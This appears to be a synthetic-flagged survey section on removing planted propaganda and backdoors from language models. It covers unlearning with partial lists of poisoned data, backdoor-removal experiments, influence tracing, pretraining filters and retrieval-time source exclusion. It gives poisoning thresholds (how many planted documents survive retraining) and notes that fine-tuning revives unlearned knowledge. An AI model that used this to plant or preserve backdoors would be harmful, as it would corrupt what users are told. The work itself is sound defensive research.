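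Model editing also supplies the correct fact, but it changes selected weights instead of training on many examples. Yoon and colleagues classify it as overwriting rather than removal. In RESTOR, NPO restored correct answers without using any correct text, so the corruption had evidently hidden the old facts rather than erased them. An edit could hide a planted claim in the same way. It may also leave answers to related questions unchanged. If an edit changes where a person was born, the model's answers about that person's nationality should change too, and researchers have built benchmarks to test for this.

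Even with the right answer available, a developer has to identify what is false in the claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those gave the figure 183. When they varied the number and the wording separately, the model still learned the false story from posts that gave the correct number but used the phrase "arrests for arson", so correcting only the number would not have removed it.

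Supplying the truth is enough when the goal is accurate answers, the claim has a settled answer, and someone has already checked it. Claims about the size of Texas or a supposed secret laboratory are good candidates. For such claims, supplying the truth is better than suppression, and it can produce a more accurate model than retraining, because a retrained model might know nothing about the subject. It is much less practical for thousands of obscure stories that nobody has fact-checked. It also can't remove a slant made up of individually true statements, since there is no false sentence to replace.

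## Unlearning when only some planted documents are found, and whether removal lasts

A developer trying to remove the Pravda network's influence could put every page from its domains into the forget set, but the list would be far from complete. The stories the network copies also appear on their original sites. Translations and paraphrases repeat the claims in other words, and developers who rewrite web pages before training create more paraphrases. Ordinary pages also quote official text, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media. A broad text search would find more of this material, but it would also find fact-checks that quote false stories to refute them, and unlearning those could make the model less accurate.

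Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study this problem of removing the effect of bad data after finding only part of it. Let M be all the planted documents in the training set D, and let F be the ones the developer has found. The share found is

α = |F| / |M|

The developer wants a model like one trained without any of the planted documents, but has found only some of them. Retraining from scratch without those documents does not produce such a model, because the new model still trains on the ones the developer missed.

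Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call removing the influence of F "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of all of M. Yoon and colleagues would use "unlearning" for removing only the influence of F. The difference matters most when planted documents repeat each other. If a developer finds 50 of 1,000 articles with the same false story, a model trained without those 50 would probably repeat the story just as often, so perfect untraining would leave the model almost unchanged.

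### How much of the planted text a developer has to find

Goel and colleagues studied image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories. In one experiment they planted a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to 1% of the training images (500 in the main case) and giving them all the same wrong label. In another they swapped the labels of half the images in two categories, such as cats and dogs. They then tested five unlearning methods, including retraining, using between 10% and 100% of the altered images as the forget set.

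Retraining did nothing against the backdoor when the developer had found less than 80% of the altered images. Finding 80% leaves 100 of the 500 in the training set, which is 0.2% of the data. The researchers saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data from the start, so 100 images are evidently enough to teach the trigger. Against the swapped labels, retraining helped steadily more as the developer found a larger share of them.

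The likely reason is the one that makes backdoors easy to plant, which is that no clean data competes with the trigger. If a backdoor needs T documents to work and the attacker has planted N, retraining removes it only if

α > 1 − T/N

In the gibberish experiment of Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents were too few for the attack to work and 250 were enough. If an attacker had planted 1,000, the developer would have to find more than 75% of them to have any chance of stopping the attack, and 90% to be fairly sure of it. With 10,000 planted, the developer would have to find 99% to be fairly sure.

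Swapped labels resemble planted beliefs more than backdoors do, because they compete with correct labels. In the earlier example of 400 planted pages and 1,000 accurate ones about the same event, planted pages make up 29% of the text. Removing half of them lowers that share to 17%, and removing 80% lowers it to 7%. A partial list of planted pages should therefore be more useful against a planted belief than against a backdoor, though this is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

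One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the altered images. SSD estimates how important each weight θ is to the found examples (I_F) and to the training data as a whole (I_D). If I_F is more than a times I_D, it shrinks the weight:

θ_new = θ · min(λ · I_D / I_F, 1)

The developer chooses a and λ. SSD involves no further training, so the model can't relearn the trigger from images the developer missed. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on one dataset and three on another, and it did nothing to undo the effects of the swapped labels.

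This may depend on how concentrated the effect is in the weights. In the backdoored classifier, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the found examples as to the rest of the data. With swapped labels, the ratio never reached 200, so no small group of weights stood out. A slant learned from thousands of varied articles is probably spread out in the same way, which would leave SSD few distinctive weights to target.

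Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved SSD by making its estimates of importance less extreme, so that it damages fewer useful weights. They also addressed a practical problem. A developer who doesn't know how much poison remains can't easily tell when to stop, so their search for the right settings uses the model's accuracy on the found poison as a guide and then goes slightly further. They ran tests in which the developer had found anything from a single poisoned image to all of them:

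| Method | Poison corrected | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the found images | 40.68% | Not given |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41% |

This is a considerable improvement. "Corrected" means that the classifier gave the right label despite the trigger. But *Potion* deals with triggers, not swapped labels, and like Goel and colleagues' work it covers only image classifiers.

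How far removal can spread beyond the found examples probably depends on what the planted examples have in common. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) tests image classifiers on corruption ranging from random mislabelling, where the bad examples share no pattern, to a trigger that appears in all of them. Propaganda could be anywhere in that range. A thousand versions of one story have a lot in common, but unlearning a false story about a laboratory would do little to remove an unrelated one about a politician's finances.

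### Failures with a complete list

A complete list doesn't guarantee success either. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. They ran the tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on GPT-2, an early language model with 355 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data.

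Some of their attacks made a model misclassify particular images, or reviews containing a trigger word. Another lowered an image classifier's accuracy on everything. They also invented a harmless attack, Gaussian poisoning, to measure whether any influence remains. It adds random noise ξ of size ε to some training inputs. If g is the direction in which changing the clean input would most increase the model's error, the score for each input is

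I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

A model that never trained on the noise has an average score of zero, and a poisoned model has a higher average. The test needs only one training run, while other rigorous tests of unlearning can require hundreds of models for comparison.

None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison, and success in one setting often didn't carry over to another. In the attack on general accuracy, poisoning 2.5% of the images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.62%. Further training on clean images raised it to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% achieved by retraining. But the same method usually failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of those two attacks in the image classifier but worked less well in GPT-2. In the attack on general accuracy, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Most of the methods still passed a standard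 privacy test for detecting whether a model was trained on a given example.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data moves a model's weights further than ordinary data does, and in directions that training on clean data barely affects. They found support for both ideas in simple regression models, which are much easier to analyse than a full neural network. This would help explain why clean post-training hardly changed the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents.

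The paper's title is broader than its evidence on language models, which comes from one small model fine-tuned for a narrow task. The eight methods tested also did not include NPO, which restored the most knowledge in the original RESTOR experiment. But *MUBox* (2025) supports the finding that success varies between attacks, reporting the same for ResNet-18, again with all the poison identified.

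### Newer results on larger language models

Later work has tested unlearning with partial lists of poisoned examples on models about 20 times larger than GPT-2. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, poisoned about 10% of a fine-tuning set so that certain trigger phrases made the model answer with unrelated science fiction. They gave each unlearning method about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples (5%) and about 120 clean ones.

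RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the poisoned examples with ordinary training on the clean ones. It first estimates how strongly each example affects the others, then gives more weight to those whose removal should weaken the unwanted behaviour without harming other behaviour. The table shows how often the triggers still worked. The retrained models were trained without any of the poisoned examples, so they show what a developer could achieve with a complete list of them.

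| Model | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent | RapidUn | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.4% | 25.3% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 38.4% | 22.4% | 3.0% |

Given only ten poisoned examples, RapidUn still lowered the triggers' success rate in Llama to 24%. Goel and colleagues' 80% figure is for retraining on data that still contains poison, whereas RapidUn never trains on the roughly 760 poisoned examples that the developer missed, so the two results are compatible. But on a larger dataset, RapidUn lowered the success rate in Llama by only 29 percentage points. Retraining lowered it by 96.7 points, so the rate must have started at least that high, and the triggers must still have worked more than two-thirds of the time after RapidUn. RapidUn took eight minutes, compared with ten hours for retraining.

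In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and backdoors planted during pretraining or continued pretraining. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing one that changed the output to capitals. Training on clean text without any trigger had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived the removal of the other kinds almost intact. The researchers found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when the removal changed the model's internal activity in similar ways for both. They suggest that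 developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of weakening an attacker's.

An attack can also seem to disappear when it has only changed its target. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that gradient ascent can move a trigger's effect from one wrong category to another, just as it can replace one false fact with another. A developer who checks only for the original wrong answer will miss this. The paper's method trains a text classifier to give the same output with and without the trigger, which requires knowing or reconstructing the trigger.

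The newer methods for removing triggers have an advantage that they wouldn't have against propaganda, because a developer can see the correct behaviour by deleting the trigger, and a planted belief has no trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues' conclusion needs some qualification for backdoors, since unlearning can now remove much of a backdoor from an 8-billion-parameter model, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. Retraining on clean data still did better in Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. None of these experiments tested a false political claim learned in pretraining, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that most studies use models of only about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

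### Tracing a false answer to its documents

Unlearning can be quick once a developer has found the planted documents, though finding them is often harder. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), using gradient ascent to unlearn about 1,000 detected examples from models that summarise text took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

Text search is the simplest way to find planted documents when the training data is available. When Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX this way, most of the weaker matches they checked involved copying, but that doesn't show how much official text the search missed. A search for shared wording will usually miss a paraphrase or a translation. It also can't show that a document changed the model.

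Influence functions address the last point. They estimate how a model's error on one answer would change if a given training document counted slightly more:

influence(z) ≈ − ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and H describes how ∇L changes as the weights change. If L measures the loss on a false answer, a strongly negative influence means the document made that answer more likely. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for an 8-billion-parameter model it would have 64 billion billion entries. Zhao and colleagues use an approximation instead, but apply it only to their small sets of poisoned and clean examples. Computing ∇L once for each document in a pretraining corpus would take roughly as much computation as training on the corpus once, so a developer would have to narrow the candidates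 first, perhaps by text search.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from the bad behaviour, which is often all a developer has. It needs as little as one affected test case to trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples, and it then retrains the model without them. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than five existing detection methods. The approach looks useful when a user reports a false answer, but the experiments don't show how accurate it would be or how much compute it would need on a web-scale corpus.

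Copies of a planted document can make its effect harder to trace. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a measure of memorisation that compares how often models get an example right when trained with and without it. If a model trained on all the archived copies of RT's "biolabs" article, leaving out one would change almost nothing, so each copy could score near zero even if the group had a large effect. A tracing method that tests documents one at a time therefore needs to group the copies first.

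### Whether removal lasts

A correction also has to last when the developer or users later modify the model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a little unrelated text restored most of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Customers who fine-tune a model for their own purposes could therefore undo a correction unintentionally. Compressing a model can also undo a correction, as it did when it brought back the censorship that had been removed from R1 1776.

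*SoK* raises the order of training as an open question. Researchers usually assume that unlearning comes after all other training, but it may then weaken the model's safety training, and repeating the safety training afterwards may undo the unlearning. An influence operation that keeps publishing makes this worse, because the developer would have to repeat the unlearning for every new batch of documents. According to the survey, repeated unlearning damages a model's general abilities more than doing it all at once. The survey also raises the possibility of malicious removal requests, which here could mean someone reporting accurate articles as propaganda.

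Researchers also disagree about how to test durability. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that fine-tuning can teach a model the missing information instead of uncovering what it still has. Some of its tests therefore use questions about invented authors and a model released before anyone had written those questions, so the model can't have learned the answers in pretraining.

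Fine-tuning on unrelated text largely avoids this difficulty because the text doesn't contain the answers, so the result from Łucki and colleagues is good evidence that the information was still in the weights. However, they studied hazardous scientific knowledge, which a model learns from many sources. A false story from a few hundred pages might be easier to remove permanently, or it might return just as readily. Zhao and colleagues say their tests don't show whether RapidUn's removal would last under paraphrased questions or long conversations.

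### Is a full retrain the only fix?

DFRLab writes that once propaganda is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", but it offers no experiment on removal. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a fix.

DFRLab's claim is wrong if the aim is only to stop the model repeating a particular falsehood, because training on true statements can be enough, as it was in Tian and Rizoiu's small models. The claim is better supported if the aim is a correction that nobody can easily reverse, because further training has undone several cheaper methods. Developers therefore have little evidence for promising that a cheaper method will last, although these failures don't prove that every such method must fail.

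If the aim is to match a model that never trained on the propaganda, retraining is the standard by definition, but the developer may not have to start from the beginning. If planted Reddit threads had entered Olmo 3 only in midtraining, its developers could return to the model saved at the end of pretraining, repeat midtraining without the threads, and then redo the later training. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in pretraining, so they would repeat less than 2% of those two stages. Returning to that saved model wouldn't help with Pravda articles from Common Crawl, which would be scattered through pretraining.

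DFRLab's claim also overstates how reliable retraining is. In *Potion*'s tests, retraining without the found images corrected only 40.68% of the poison, less than half as much as either of the methods that need less computation. The new model still learned the trigger from the images that the developer had missed. A model retrained without Pravda's sites could likewise learn its stories from copies on other sites.

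## What can be done before training and at the moment of answering

Removing planted pages before training is much cheaper than retraining the model afterward. Developers mostly use three kinds of filter. A blocklist removes pages that come from listed websites or contain listed words. A quality classifier scores how well written or informative a page seems. A content classifier detects a particular kind of material, such as pornography or dangerous biology.

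Quality classifiers probably do the least against propaganda, because they judge how well a text is written. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on fine-tuning data that included examples known to weaken a model's safety training. Openly harmful examples tended to get low scores, though some survived even very strict selection. Examples that looked harmless scored about as well as ordinary ones, so a developer could remove them only by discarding a lot of good data. Filtering with one classifier increased the proportion of harmful examples in the remaining data. The experiment did not cover pretraining or political claims, but well-edited propaganda should also pass these filters.

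### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

The best evidence that filtered knowledge stays out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attempt to train models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. A keyword search first picked out documents containing at least two terms from a specialised list. This cleared the other 92% or so of the pretraining documents with almost no computation. A small classifier could then check the documents picked out, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In pretraining, the researchers preferred to remove too much, so they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had picked out, 8.42% of the total.

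O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data scored at chance level on one of the two main tests of the unwanted knowledge, and about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. When fine-tuned on the kind of text that had been filtered out, they still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly defeated the post-training safeguards but did not teach the filtered models the unwanted knowledge.

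Unlearning is not yet this durable. Filtering also meets the strictest standard of removal, at least for the documents it catches, because the model never trained on them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. In tests on medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing documents. Filtering was also more effective in larger models and, with enough computing power, worked despite labelling errors. This method might help remove the official Chinese phrases that Waight and colleagues found on company websites, since it could cut one paragraph and keep the rest of the page.

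Developers also have a reason not to filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models perform best with no filter when good data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. This is a weaker argument against a narrow filter than against discarding most of the web to improve quality, since O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities after narrow filtering.

### Whether a filter can recognise propaganda

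Filtering propaganda out of training data is harder than filtering out a whole subject such as biology, because the filter has to remove one position on a topic and keep the others, and a false story uses much the same vocabulary as the article that refutes it.

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how hard this is. They took 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions on Russia mainly harm Europe, and collected search results about them in nine languages. Trained coders judged that 388 of the 2,183 pages (18%) supported the narrative in question. The researchers then tested several automatic methods against these judgements:

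| Method | Supporting pages it found | Flagged pages that were supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of known propaganda sites | 35% | 43% |
| SetFit, a small classifier trained on the coders' labels | 44% | 61% |
| GPT-5-nano | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 73% |

Of the supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers, so a longer list of propaganda sites would not catch them.

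In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), NewsGuard promises guardrails that "completely" detox infected models. It sells ratings of news sources, and Tonneau and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that any filter based on sources alone could do this.

GPT-5.4's result would also look worse on a real corpus. Its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the pages that did not support a narrative. Let r be the share of supporting pages that a filter finds, f its rate of false alarms, and q the share of pages that support the narrative. The share of flagged pages that deserve removal is

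r·q / [r·q + f·(1 − q)]

In the search results, q was 18%. If only 2% of a corpus's pages on these subjects supported the narratives, the formula would give about 20%, so about four out of five removals would be mistakes.

Those mistakes would be systematic. The most common error, especially in the smaller models, was to classify a page that discussed a narrative as endorsing it. A filter with this fault would delete many fact-checks along with the propaganda. O'Brien and colleagues could accept removing too much because they wanted the model to learn nothing about the subject.

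A small classifier needs little compute to process a web-scale corpus, but the small ones in this test performed much worse than the large models. Tonneau and colleagues think this is mainly because they had so few supporting pages to learn from, so more labelled examples might narrow the gap.

Filtering may also work better against planted beliefs than against slant. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A false story about a laboratory resembles precise knowledge, while a slant towards a government is closer to a tendency. Still, Waight and colleagues created a slant by adding scripted news, so leaving such news out would presumably prevent some slant. Nobody seems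 to have tested this by training one model with a propaganda filter and one without.

### Who decides what counts as propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, whose developers believe they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda before training. They removed websites on public and custom blocklists, including those banned under EU sanctions. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian material, so they sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

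The developers justify the filter by arguing that Russian law has already suppressed opposing views. Public opposition to the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages about it mostly express one view, whatever their writers think. That is a good reason to distrust the text as a sample of Russian opinion. But deleting the whole topic also deletes the dissent that got past the censors, and the developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. They did not test whether the filter changed the model's answers, and they warn that the model may still produce propaganda.

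Even trained people often disagree about individual pages. Tonneau and colleagues' coders reached an agreement score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pages dealing with whether Western media censor important information, but on only 5% of those dealing with whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. A filter is therefore easier to defend when it targets checkable claims.

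The coders marked one commentary in *taz*, a German daily, as supporting a Kremlin narrative. It argued that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. A filter that agreed with the coders on every page would have deleted it, although it is an ordinary opinion in an independent newspaper.

Developers can filter by a list of state media instead of judging each page, but the lists change. In 2025 the database used by *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to state-controlled. The change moved 58% of the American pages in the study's English collection into the controlled category. A developer who filtered by the new label would lose years of Radio Free Europe's reporting that the old label would have kept.

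The organisations that make such lists are also political targets. The US government used an immigration policy to ban Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index, from travelling to the country. A federal court had put the policy on hold by July 2026.

In small languages, a filter against state media can remove a noticeable part of the language itself. Multiplying state media's share of each language's web pages by the part that comes from controlled outlets shows how much would go:

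| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets | Share of all pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |

These are probably also some of the better-edited pages in those languages, so a developer would have to weigh reducing the model's slant against making it write the language less well.

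### When reliable publishers block crawlers

The balance of a training set also depends on what is missing from it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counted English pages from state and public media in web crawls and found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of them in 2013, about 60% from late 2016, and 93% by mid-2025. The last increase came mainly because independent broadcasters opted out, as described earlier. With labels from 2022, the share still rose from 33% to 82%, so the reclassification of American outlets explains only part of the rise. The count leaves out private newspapers, and state and public media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so controlled outlets remain a small part of the English web.

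On a single subject, though, missing accurate pages can matter as much as planted ones. In the earlier example, there were 400 planted pages and 1,000 accurate ones, so the planted pages made up 29% of the text. If publishers withdrew 600 of the accurate pages, the planted share would rise to 50% without any new propaganda. To bring it back to 29%, a developer would have to find and remove 240 of the 400 planted pages. Licensing the missing articles would have the same effect without anyone having to decide what counts as propaganda.

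### Recording where text came from

Provenance checks use a text's origin instead of its content. Graf and colleagues propose three of them for reader comments:

- The software that extracts text from a page could remove comments, or filter them separately from the article.
- Developers could flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- They could compare snapshots of the same page over time and treat newly added comments as riskier.

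Separating comments from articles looks most useful, because current filters score only whole documents. Removing all comments would block the route that the researchers estimated had a 0.13% chance of success. It would not help with forums, where users' posts are the main text. Comparing snapshots would also flag many legitimate comments, so it would work better as one signal among several.

Website owners can also make it harder to plant disinformation by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating posts. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of pages with comments run on WordPress, so changing its default settings could protect much of the web at once.

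None of this would stop the Pravda network, which publishes on its own sites. Against such campaigns, DFRLab proposes auditing shared archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before anyone trains on it. One audit could serve many developers, including the small and open-weight ones that DFRLab considers most exposed because they rely on public data and filter it less rigorously. An audit would work best against campaigns whose sites investigators have already listed, and would catch less of the text that has spread to other sites. It would also give the auditor a lot of influence over what many models learn. Archive operators could reduce that influence by publishing labels for harmful material and letting each developer decide what to remove.

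### Excluding and labelling sources when a chatbot answers

Filtering training data does not protect a chatbot from what it finds by searching. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models could use it almost as well as unfiltered ones. The reverse is also true. A chatbot with search chooses its words according to

p_θ(y | x, d)

where x is the question, d is the text of the pages it found, and y is the answer. Filtering the training data changes the weights θ. Excluding or labelling a website changes only d, so anything the model learned from that website in training remains.

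GDI proposes exclusion lists of sites linked to hostile states, updated as the sites change, and calls this a partial solution. In its test on Claude, it excluded 191 sites. Some of these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one of 34 with it. But the list did not clearly change how many answers agreed with the false or contested claim. The count was 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

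The list therefore kept the sites out, but there is no evidence yet that it made the answers more accurate. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have answered as if the question's assumptions were true. Excluding sites also can't fill a data void. If only propaganda sites cover a story, the search returns almost nothing, and the chatbot has to either report that it found nothing or answer from its weights.

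Labeling a source keeps it available and lets readers know what it is. GDI considers it acceptable for a chatbot to cite a state outlet if it names the outlet and says whether anyone else has confirmed the claim. In GDI's audit, Claude flagged or contradicted the claims it repeated 60% of the time and Mistral did so 20% of the time, so chatbots can do this but don't do it reliably.

Slocum and colleagues found that warning labels had little effect on plausible claims, but their labels were in training documents and did not appear when the model answered, so the finding does not settle whether labels on search results would work. A label on a search result is in the model's context as it writes, and the chatbot can pass it on to the reader. Labeling still requires someone to make a list of state media, which raises the same disputes over who belongs on it.

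Searching a wider mix of sources doesn't solve the problem either if the sources are all state media. In the experiment on territorial disputes in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, models that searched the state media of every country involved gave more consistent answers across languages than models that searched only one country's. But their answers agreed least often with Wikipedia, the paper's measure of accuracy.

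### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate their training data. Developers of general-purpose models, which chatbots run on, have separate duties under Article 53, in force since August 2025. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, these include being open about training data and respecting copyright holders who opt out. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds that developers should use lawful sources, avoid piracy sites and give copyright holders a way to complain.

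These duties mainly protect copyright and don't require a developer to check whether a page is true. Disclosure could help outside researchers decide which datasets to audit, but a summary that names Common Crawl does not show which of its pages got through the filters. The duty to respect opt-outs may even make the imbalance worse, because it gives legal force to publishers' decisions to withdraw their work, while state outlets that want to be read have no reason to opt out.

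EU sanctions affect training data more directly. Since March 2022 the EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets, and TildeOpen's developers treat removing those outlets' websites from training data as a legal obligation. The ban was written for broadcasting and distribution, so other developers may not read it as covering training.

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and their partners published voluntary guidance on AI data security in May 2025. It advises organisations to record where their data comes from and to use digital signatures and checksums to detect tampering. Like the integrity checks described earlier, these measures would detect later changes to a dataset but not disinformation that was already in the data when it was collected, such as a Pravda article.
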